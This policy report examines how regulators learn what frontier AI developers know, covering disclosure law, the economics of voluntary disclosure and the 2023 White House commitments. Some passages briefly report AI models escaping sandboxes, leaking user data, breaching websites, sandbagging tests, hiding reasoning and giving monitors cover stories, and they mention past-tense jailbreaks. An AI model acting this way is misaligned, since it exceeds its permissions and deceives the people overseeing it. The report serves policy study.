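# How regulators learn what leading AI developers know when no law requires disclosure

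## What AI developers know that regulators do not

Information asymmetry is a situation in which one party to a relationship knows things that bear on the other's decisions and the other does not. For example, the seller of a used car knows about faults that the buyer can only guess at. In the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), the better-informed party is the frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The other party is the regulator, a term used broadly here because many of the public bodies that assess AI have no power to issue orders. It covers both a state attorney general who can pursue a company for fines and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models only when their developers agree.

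The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to guide, lists information asymmetry as one of four groups of obstacles to managing AI risk, along with gaps in scientific understanding, market failures and poor coordination between institutions. Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model scored on their own tests, and much of this never reaches outsiders. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting on thin evidence may lead to rules that do nothing or do harm, while waiting leaves society exposed. Information asymmetry makes waiting harder to defend, since some of the evidence a government is waiting for may already be in a company's files.

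### What stays inside the company

Companies usually disclose little about their training data, including its sources and how they processed it. This matters for safety as well as copyright. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. A regulator who does not know whether a developer filtered its data cannot easily tell whether a model lacks such knowledge or refuses to share it. Several laws cover models based on the amount of computing power used to train them, known as compute, and only the developer can calculate that amount for an unreleased model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists compute among the facts a regulator needs to establish that it has jurisdiction.

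The public learns the results of internal tests when the company chooses to publish them. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox, a sealed test environment, in 1.5% of test runs. The figure appeared in the model's report, also called a system card, which a developer publishes to describe a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Axios reporter Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, included Anthropic's caveat that these were adversarial experiments, built so that no model could solve the task without escaping. The figure is close to meaningless without that caveat, and Anthropic is the source of both.

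Outsiders can see even less of developers' security. A developer's most valuable asset is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copies them has the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, lists several protections, including insider-threat detection and access controls, and notes that outsiders could not tell whether the leading developers used them.

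AI developers know of many accidents that have not become public, if the September article by Mills is right. Its unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had got round guardrails, escaped sandboxes or hijacked websites. The total includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents so far were not known to have caused harm in the real world. A regulator would want to separate the serious cases from the trivial ones, but an outsider cannot do so.

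Developers publish least about what happens to a model after release. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave 14 major developers an average score of 15% for openness about their models' downstream impact. One exception is Anthropic's index of how people use Claude, which shows that use is concentrated in software development and technical writing. When a model's weights are freely downloadable, the developer may know little more than the regulator about how it is used, because the copies run on other people's machines.

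### Withheld, unexamined and unmeasurable facts

That last case shows that companies are not withholding everything regulators do not know. Sometimes a company knows a fact and withholds it. Sometimes it could find out but has not looked, and sometimes nobody yet knows how to measure the thing in question. Each of these gaps calls for a different remedy, and a government that picks the wrong one will achieve very little.

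The remedy for withheld facts is disclosure that can be checked. Bommasani and colleagues draw on two older industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies funded campaigns to cast doubt on the finding. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, but the company continued to describe climate projections in public as uncertain or speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco case that transparency alone is not enough, because a company can distort evidence that is already public, and that someone independent has to verify its claims. The parallel with AI is only partial, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic often talk publicly about the dangers of their technology. They mostly hold back the details, such as which model a danger involves, how often it occurs, what safeguards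 were in place, and what the company did next.

A company can also answer every question honestly and still leave the regulator uninformed, because it has not examined the facts itself. In September 2026 OpenAI was working out the extent of misbehavior by its own agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). They had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked", according to Mills. If a regulator had asked for a complete list of incidents that summer, OpenAI might have been unable to supply one. Regulators can address this by requiring companies to test their models and keep logs, or by securing access for outside researchers, who far outnumber any company's safety staff and do not share its blind spots. Bommasani and colleagues consider developers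 on their own "simply inadequate" to understand the risks of so new a technology. They also point out that companies' terms of service often forbid independent safety research, so researchers who look for flaws risk a ban or a lawsuit. A rule that covers only what a company already knows may even make things worse, because the easiest way for the company to comply is to investigate less.

Disclosure cannot give regulators facts that developers are unable to measure. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the world. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to measure; a model may find a shortcut through a multiple-choice test. In one study they cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving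 unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get round safety training. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, and in experiments some have underperformed when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical thresholds for reliability. Computer scientists cannot yet offer an equivalent for AI, so regulators who saw all of a developer's files would share its uncertainty. Research can help reduce that uncertainty, and disclosure can support the research by giving more people material to study.

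If a model report gives no figure for how much the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, outsiders cannot tell why. The company may have the figure and prefer not to publish it, may never have run the test, or may have run it and decided that the result meant nothing. A regulator has to work out which is true before it can sensibly ask for anything, and it usually needs the company's help to do so.

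### Models that never leave the company

Regulators may not know to ask about a model that is deployed internally, meaning used inside the company that built it, because they may not know it exists. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use.

Outsiders can learn about a released model even if its developer does not co-operate, because customers complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors analyse it. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use produces none of this information, which they say creates a circular problem for regulators. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under its authority, then demands information, then judges whether the company has complied. To establish authority over an internal model, the regulator would need to know facts such as how much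 compute went into it, what it can do and what the company uses it for, but it cannot demend those facts until it has established authority.

Their clearest example is a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights on request. But officials could send a request only to a company they knew to be covered, and the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only when a system left the developer's custody. A company could break the law by running a very capable model internally for years, and nobody outside the company would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

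Internal models are also harder to assess once found. Companies often run versions without the training to refuse harmful requests, and may give these models access that no customer gets, such as the ability to change experimental code or start new training runs. The systems also change constantly. Kwon and Casper imagine one that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February by adding training or tools. By March it may be substantially different, though no single change was large enough to trigger a report under the company's own criteria. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins.

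Companies use internal models to build later models, not only as drafts of public ones, so choices that nobody outside the company can see affect what the public gets and how soon.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on November 24, made it a little clearer how large the gap between what developers and regulators knew had grown. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some people thought the companies should stop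 training new ones. Sources also described models that hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a "cover story", in which case the developers do not know some of the relevant facts either.

The article's sources are anonymous, and readers cannot check what they said. Still, there were many of them, and the companies' replies did not dispute the central point. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. If the people who favour internal-only use prevail, outsiders will see no sign of the strongest models.

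Before then, the public had learned of these models through achievements that companies wanted to publicize and accidents that reached other people's computers. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, that came from an unreleased version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other mathematical results. Unreleased models were also behind some of the year's worst safety incidents, including the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face. A regulator cannot rely on publicity, accidents, or employees talking to a reporter to learn about unreleased models.

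### Reasons for secrecy and the limits of regulators

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Their methods for building and testing models come from very expensive research, and a competitor who read a full account could avoid much of the cost. Security details help thieves, and Kwon and Casper expect foreign states to treat internal models as intelligence targets. Some safety tests have a model attempt parts of a dangerous task, such as developing a weapon, and a complete record of a successful test could serve as instructions. But secrecy can also hide things that deserve no protection, and Bengio and colleagues mention the use of copyrighted or unlicensed training data.

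These arguments mostly apply to publishing, and are much weaker against telling a government body in confidence. Companies reply that confidential information can still leak through a security breach or a public records request. Regulators in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals already verify sensitive information without exposing it, and Kwon and Casper see no reason in principle why AI regulators could not do the same. But they warn that it requires secure facilities, careful protocols and people who understand the information.

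Technical experts in AI are scarce in government. Some public institutions struggle to build the capacity to engage with AI research, according to Bengio and colleagues, and major legislation typically takes years while the best models improve from month to month. Regulators also cannot check a developer's work by repeating it, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues calculate that on past trends the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. An agency that received every test log from every frontier developer would probably be unable to read most of them in time to use them. This limits what any disclosure, voluntary or compulsory, can achieve, and it gives regulators a reason to prefer information that somebody competent has already checked.

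### Binding disclosure law in December 2026

Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to disclose some information, including a public summary of training data. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, developers can comply by following a Code of Practice, which calls for detailed reports to regulators when a model goes on the market and reports of serious incidents at any stage of the model's life. But Kwon and Casper find that when a company keeps a model internal, the main document regulators receive is a high-level description of the company's safety processes.

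California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework (their policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them) and a transparency report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Every quarter, they must also send the state a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But Kwon and Casper note that the law doesn't require the underlying test data and gives the state no means of verifying the summaries. The law also requires risk reviews when a company decides to use a model "extensively" within the company, but it doesn't define "extensively".

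New York's RAISE Act is close to a copy of California's law, but it has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and a register of large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The state opened the register on November 10, 2026, though the law doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. The register will show who the developers are but not what they are running internally. The incident reports will be exempt from the state's public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes. Fines run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026, which starts in 2027 and also requires an independent audit. Neither of the other two states requires one, according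 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The United States has no general federal law requiring such disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts how the federal government has opposed the states' efforts, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. Much therefore still depends on a company's consent, including access to the test data behind a summary sent to California and early access to a model for government testers in London or Washington. Nearly everything that American developers told their own government between 2023 and the end of 2025 also depended on their consent.

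## When a company gains by telling a regulator the truth

A company that is free to keep quiet will usually disclose what it knows only if it expects to gain. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, mostly by looking at what sellers tell customers. They found conditions under which nearly every seller volunteers the truth, including most of those with something to hide. These conditions are strict, and they are harder for regulators to meet than for customers.

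### The market for lemons

The theory starts with a market in which sellers cannot prove the quality of what they sell. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, offered an explanation of why a car loses so much of its price as soon as it leaves the showroom. An owner soon learns whether a car is good or bad (a "lemon"), but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad used cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them, and the cars left on sale are worse than average. When buyers realise this, they offer less, and more owners withdraw their cars.

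In Akerlof's numerical example, the market disappears. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every sale could benefit both sides. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell, and those cars have an average quality of 0.5. Buyers value that quality at 0.75, so they refuse to pay 1. At any price p, the cars on offer have an average quality of p/2, buyers value them at 0.75p, and nobody buys.

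Akerlof also noted that when buyers judge by the average quality on the market, the return on a good product goes mainly to sellers as a group rather than to the one who sold it. An AI developer that spends heavily on safety is in this position if a regulator cannot tell it from a careless competitor. Its spending improves the industry's reputation, and the competitor benefits without spending anything.

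### Why silence unravels

Many sellers, unlike Akerlof's car owners, can back up what they say. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, worked out what happens when a seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie, because buyers can check his claims afterwards.

His example is a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller doesn't state the number, a buyer should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller promises at least six, the box contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Vagueness only costs the seller money, so he reveals the true number. Economists call this unravelling. Buyers treat silence as bad news, so almost every seller discloses.

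The same reasoning works for safety scores. Suppose that AI developers' scores run evenly from 0 to 100, that a regulator can check any score a developer reports, and that every developer wants the regulator to think as highly of it as possible. The regulator assigns each silent developer the average score of the silent group. If nobody reports, that average is 50. Every developer above 50 gains by reporting, which leaves a silent group between 0 and 50 with an average of 25. Developers above 25 now gain by reporting, and the average falls to 12.5, then to 6.25. After seven rounds it is below 0.4. *BA 932 Session 5 Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding* (Jiang, 2023), a set of lecture slides, takes the same steps for investors valuing a company. A developer that foresees these rounds will report at once, so they need not happen one after another.

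Grossman showed that this does not depend on competition or on buyers' experience. It holds even for a monopolist selling to people who will never deal with it again, when the temptation to mislead is greatest. He concluded that where disclosure costs nothing, the law should forbid lying but need not require sellers to speak. A broad duty to disclose might even do harm, because sellers who feared lawsuits would give buyers too many irrelevant facts. But he thought such a duty could help when buyers don't know what to ask, as with the many possible defects of a house. A regulator who does not know that an internal model exists has the same difficulty. Grossman told readers to view his policy conclusion "with extreme caution", since the theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

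Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party selects the evidence that a decision-maker sees. He had regulated firms and regulators in mind as well as salesmen and customers. His proof requires that the decision-maker can detect when something is missing. In effect, a company must be able to prove each fact it reports and also that it has reported everything it knows. It is hard to see how an AI developer could prove that it had reported every test it has run.

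Milgrom also considered a decision-maker who can absorb only part of the evidence, and found that the interested party will then report the most favourable part. Suppose a developer has ten test results, drawn independently from an even spread between 0 and 100, and a regulator has time to read three. The developer sends its best three, which will average about 82, although the average of all ten is about 50. A regulator who takes the three as typical will overestimate the average by about 32 points. The regulator can correct for this only if it knows that the three are the best of ten. It can then infer that the other seven are no better than the worst of the three, about 73, and so average about 36, which brings its estimate for all ten back to about 50.

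### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman's theorem covers facts such as the weight of a diamond, which any third party can confirm. It does not cover a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody can settle what "best" means. The theorem therefore applies better to an AI developer's reported score on a published test than to its claim that a model is safe.

Grossman suggested warranties for qualities that are hard to check. A manufacturer may be unable to prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, which anyone can observe. A complete warranty protects the buyer whatever the car's quality, and Grossman showed that a rational buyer will take anything less as an attempt to mislead. Similarly, an AI developer could accept liability for specified harms. But this works worst for catastrophes, which regulators fear most, because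 a company can pay no more than its assets and insurance cover.

### Disclosure costs and missing results

Even a claim that is easy to check can be expensive to make. A test report may help competitors or thieves, for example. Robert Verrecchia added a cost of this kind to the model in 1983. Suppose reporting costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points, whatever its score. A developer with score x then gets x − 10 if it reports. If every developer below some threshold t keeps quiet, the silent group runs from 0 to t and averages t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

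t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20

For any cost c, the threshold for reporting is 2c. If the cost is 10, a developer with a score of 30 gets 20 by reporting and 10 by keeping quiet, so it reports. A developer with a score of 15 would get only 5 by reporting, so it keeps quiet. If the cost reaches 50, nobody reports. Jiang derives the same kind of threshold for Verrecchia's original model, in which values follow a bell curve, and shows that it rises with the cost.

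The regulator can still correctly estimate that the silent fifth of developers score 10 on average, but it cannot tell a developer that scores 2 from one that scores 19. It has the most reason to care about such differences at the bottom of the scale.

The cost also gives developers a reason to agree to say nothing. When reporting costs 10 points, four in five developers report, so the average loss across the industry is 8 points per developer. The reports change which developers look good, but the average score stays at 50. Developers would therefore be 8 points better off on average if they could all commit to silence before they knew their scores. Unravelling works only if such an agreement would break down.

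*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why companies also withhold facts that competitors could not use. One explanation is that outsiders do not know whether the managers have the information at all. Suppose each developer has a probability q of having no test result, and cannot prove that it has none. Developers with bad results can then stay silent, because outsiders cannot distinguish them from developers with no results.

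Let y be the score that the regulator assigns to silent developers. A developer with a result reports it only if it is above y. The silent group therefore consists of all the untested developers, who make up a share q of the industry and average 50, and the tested developers below y, who make up a share (1 − q) × y/100 and average y/2. For the regulator's estimate to be right, y must equal the average of the whole group:

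y = [50q + (1 − q)(y/100)(y/2)] / [q + (1 − q)(y/100)]

Writing s for y/100 and multiplying out gives (1 − q)s² + 2qs − q = 0. The positive solution is s = √q/(1 + √q), so:

y = 100 × √q/(1 + √q)

When q is one half, y is about 41. Out of 100 developers, 50 have no result and would score 50 on average. About 21 have a result below 41, and their average is about 21. The average across both groups is about 41. A developer that keeps quiet about a score of 5 gets the same 41 as one that never ran the test. Even if only one developer in 100 lacks a result, those with scores below 9 can still protect themselves by keeping quiet.

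| Obstacle | Tested developers who stay silent | Average of everyone silent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Practically none | 0 |
| Reporting costs 5 points | Those below 10 | 5 |
| Reporting costs 10 points | Those below 20 | 10 |
| Reporting costs 25 points | Those below 50 | 25 |
| 10% of developers have no result | Those below 24 | 24 |
| 50% of developers have no result | Those below 41 | 41 |
| 90% of developers have no result | Those below 49 | 49 |

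Bad news from another source can lead a company to disclose a result it has been hiding. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended Dye's model to cases where investors learn bad news independently. Suppose a leak leads the regulator to lower its estimate of a silent developer's score from 41 to 25. A developer that has been withholding a score of 35 now gains by reporting it. If too little time has passed since the leak to run the test, the report also reveals that the developer was withholding the score before.

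A regulator should be sceptical of what companies report as well as of their silence. Jiang's slides include a 1994 model by Shin in which a company publishes all its good news and suppresses the bad. For example, there might be six equally likely safety levels, and a company might have an even chance of finding out whether its model reaches each one. The company announces that the model reaches at least level 3. If companies published everything they knew, the chance that the model was no better than level 3 would be 25%. If they publish every pass and omit every failure, the chance is 53%, because a company with a better model might well have had a higher pass to announce.

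### A duty to disclose and the incentive to test

In Dye's model, chance determines whether a company has a result. Real companies choose which tests to run, and disclosure rules affect their choices. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Steven Shavell found that sellers who may keep bad results to themselves have too strong an incentive to acquire information, and that a duty to disclose weakens that incentive.

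The safety scores show why. When half of developers have a result, an untested developer gets 41. If it runs the test, it has a 59% chance of scoring above 41, and its average score in that case is about 71. Otherwise it withholds the result and still gets 41. Testing therefore raises its expected score to about 59, a gain of about 17 points.

Now suppose the law makes developers publish any results they have, and they all obey. A silent developer must be untested, so the regulator gives it 50. A developer that runs the test has to publish the result, good or bad, so its expected score is also 50. Testing no longer raises the score it can expect from the regulator, and if bad results could lead to a fine or a lawsuit, the developer has a reason to avoid the test. It may still run the test to find and fix faults, or because customers want the results.

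A government can avoid the problem by requiring developers to both run the test and publish the result. A regulator that cannot require either could announce that it will treat untested models as riskier than average. If it gave silent developers a score of 20, a developer would gain an average of 32 points by running the test, because it could still withhold a result below 20. But the regulator would have to keep to this policy even though untested models in the example average 50.

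### Experiments on silence and partial disclosure

Unravelling also needs an audience that draws the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reports a laboratory test of this. One participant, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. Another, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should report, and receivers should take silence to mean 1. In practice, senders reported high numbers but tended to withhold low ones. Many receivers guessed too high when the sender said nothing, unless they got repeated feedback about the true numbers.

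This kind of trust discourages disclosure just as a cost does. If a regulator overestimates silent developers by 10 points, the threshold solves t = t/2 + 10, which again gives 20. But here the regulator is wrong on average, because it assigns 20 to silent developers whose true average is 10. Regulators are also unlikely to get the feedback that helped in the laboratory, because they may not find out what a silent company knew for years, if ever.

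In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with incomplete information about AI. They recruited 330 people online to make 30 decisions each about whether images showed skin cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers set the number of bad systems at three, six or nine.

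Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was incomplete because a third of the bad systems had labels as good as the good systems' labels. A group of 30 also saw the quality of each system's data, which revealed which systems were bad, but the researchers tested this full disclosure only with nine bad systems.

The accuracy label did not make people delegate more often, but it helped them avoid bad systems. Compared with people who saw only names, they got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were bad. With nine bad systems, the gain was about 0.3, too small to distinguish from chance. The gain shrank largely because a person who chooses only among systems with the better label has a seven in eight chance of picking a good one when three are bad, two in three when six are bad, and one in four when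 nine are bad. Full disclosure added about three correct answers out of ten, but people still delegated only 58% of their decisions, even though they could identify a system that was right nine times in ten.

The experiment shows that an incomplete label can be useful if most products are good, but becomes less useful as bad products with good labels become more common. It did not test whether companies volunteer information, because the researchers decided what participants saw. Regulators have more expertise than the participants, but if they see only accuracy scores, they also won't be able to tell some bad systems from good ones.

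Evidence from real markets also shows incomplete unravelling. Reviewing earlier research, Erlei and colleagues report that when nutrition labels are voluntary, makers of healthier food tend to disclose and makers of less healthy food often do not. Mandatory labels shifted demand by making the bad attributes visible. In health care, however, public report cards led some providers to select patients by risk, so compulsory measures can also be manipulated.

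### How a regulator differs from a buyer

A customer who hears bad news about a product pays less for it or goes elsewhere. A regulator may be able to fine the company, delay a release, inform other agencies or use the news to argue for a stricter law. These consequences fall mainly on companies with bad results, whereas in Verrecchia's model the cost of disclosure is the same for every company.

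Suppose reporting is free, but the regulator delays any model with a reported score below 30, and a delay lowers the developer's payoff by 20 points. Developers with scores of 30 or more report as before. If all those below 30 keep quiet, each ends up with their average score of 15, while a developer that admitted to a score of 29 would end up with 29 − 20 = 9. None of them reports, and the regulator cannot tell which of the silent models are the most dangerous. If the regulator also delays the models of silent developers, keeping quiet yields 15 − 20 = −5, while admitting to 29 still yields 9, so the developer with a score of 29 reports and unravelling starts again.

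A regulator that wants companies to report bad news must therefore treat silence at least as severely as a bad report, or be more lenient with companies that report. One way to be more lenient is to offer a safe harbour, a legal promise not to punish companies for information they share under set conditions. Aviation regulators have used safe harbours for safety reports.

Many regulators cannot penalise silence, because they need evidence of a hazard before they act or have no power to act at all. This in effect guarantees a silent company a score. Suppose the law obliges a regulator to treat silent developers as average, with a score of 50. Developers above 50 then report and the rest do not, so the regulator hears only from the companies it has least reason to worry about. This happens even when everybody can see that the silent developers must be below average. If the burden of reporting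 is equivalent to losing 10 points, only developers above 60 report.

*Seeking Truth for Power* (2004), by Cary Coglianese, Richard Zeckhauser and Edward Parson, examines the regulator's side of the problem. Regulators need facts about an industry to write good rules. Companies often have the best facts, but they know that what they reveal may lead to stricter rules. The article emphasises informal contact between officials and companies as a source of information, alongside formal legal demands.

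A new rule hurts some companies more than others, which gives regulators another way to learn what developers know. A developer with strong security may welcome a standard that its competitors would struggle to meet, and so may tell the government about a danger that other companies would rather not discuss. The regulator has to allow for this motive, because such a company will talk most readily about the dangers it has already dealt with.

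### The threat of regulation

The threat of binding rules can lead companies to act voluntarily, even when the regulator has no powers yet. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this for pollution in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, the public has to bear the costs of organising before it can press for a law, and companies can prevent the campaign by cleaning up voluntarily.

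As a simplified example, suppose a strict law would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign to win it would cost the public 30. The public would gain 70 by campaigning, so companies can prevent the campaign by voluntarily doing something worth slightly more than 70. If the campaign would cost 80, they need to offer only slightly more than 20. The voluntary measures are weaker than the law they prevent, and can be weaker still when laws are hard to pass. But the public may still be better off than if it had fought for the law, because it avoids the cost of the campaign.

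Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also looked at data on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases more where the threat had grown.

The threat of regulation may not encourage disclosure the way it encourages pollution cuts. A factory that cuts its pollution makes a law seem less necessary, but a developer that reports a dangerous capability or a serious accident may make a law more likely. The threat gives companies a reason to publish policies, describe their precautions and report good results. It gives them much less reason to volunteer the facts that would best justify regulating them, unless they expect those facts to come out anyway or want the law themselves. And once the threat recedes, a company has less to lose by breaking a voluntary promise.

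### What voluntary disclosure needs

In theory, a company will volunteer bad news as well as good only if four conditions hold. Someone outside the company must be able to check its claims. The regulator must know that the company has the information, which is easier when every developer runs the same test at the same stage. Disclosure must do the company little harm, taking into account what competitors, courts and the regulator might do with the information. And staying silent must bring a worse response than telling the truth.

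A regulator can make up for a heavier reporting burden by treating silence more harshly, and vice versa. A developer reports when its score, minus the burden of reporting, is higher than the score it would get by staying silent. If that burden is equivalent to losing 10 points, a regulator could still hear from nearly everyone by treating silent developers as though they had scored −10, for instance by holding back their models until they reported. Neither measure can replace checking, because a company that can safely invent a good score can report that instead of staying silent about a bad one.

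A testing institute without legal powers can help check what companies disclose, and it can make disclosure less damaging to them by keeping results confidential. But it cannot block a model's release, so it depends on customers, investors or legislators to penalize companies that stay silent.

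## The promises made to the White House in 2023

Leading AI companies made their first major promises to a government on July 21, 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the White House on eight voluntary commitments about safety, security and public trust. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed on September 12. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product.

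The companies signed under an open threat of regulation. In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House called the July commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". When it announced the second group of companies in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), it said it was also moving "urgently on regulatory action". The companies intended their promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

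### What the companies promised

The companies agreed to have both their own staff and outside experts red-team their models, which means attacking or misusing a model to find its flaws. They also agreed to protect the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders who reported weaknesses, and help users recognise AI-generated sound and images. They promised to research risks to society such as bias, and to work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The commitments on information sharing and public reporting matter most to a regulator trying to learn what developers know.

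The information-sharing commitment is weaker than its title suggests. Companies promised to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Their only definite duty was to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. That forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about risks, and companies will engage with governments "as appropriate". A company could join a forum, tell officials nothing about its models and still plausibly claim to have kept its word. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version of the text, added that any sharing through the forum should be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. A company could therefore cite a confidentiality clause in one of its own contracts to justify withholding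 information.

The companies made a firmer promise about public reporting. They would publish a report on every significant new model they released to the public, covering its capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. The report would include safety evaluations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, and would describe the company's red-teaming and safety procedures. Companies could leave out findings about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish, and they decided which findings those were. They did not have to report on models they kept for internal use.

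Both versions also limited which models counted. In July, the commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could release its best model yet without having to report on it if the model was weaker than GPT-4. In September the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own current best. Cohere's next flagship would now count even if it was far behind OpenAI's. A company's smaller and cheaper models still fell outside the commitments, however many people used them. Neither version named anyone to decide whether one model was "overall more powerful" than another, so each company could judge for itself.

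### Scoring the signatories

Journalists made the first checks, a year after the commitments. MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking, but it was unclear what the commitments had changed. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

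Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, made the first comprehensive assessment. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats and whether it reported its model's limitations. They searched by hand and with an AI search tool, used only what the companies themselves had published, and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. They then made 480 judgements across 16 companies, giving a company one if its documents showed that it had met an indicator and zero otherwise.

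Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363, or 76%. Two people guessing at random would agree on about half, so the scores depended a good deal on interpretation. The whole team discussed the other 117 items and settled on a score for each. They attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. It is hard to say, for instance, what a company must do to fulfill a promise to advance privacy.

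The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

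Security of model weights had the lowest average, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These headline figures count Palantir as a zero. The study's detailed tables give Palantir full marks by default because the researchers did not believe it was a frontier developer. That raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies at zero. Only Anthropic's documents indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. Meta had announced that it intended to have one, but the researchers found no evidence that it had followed through.

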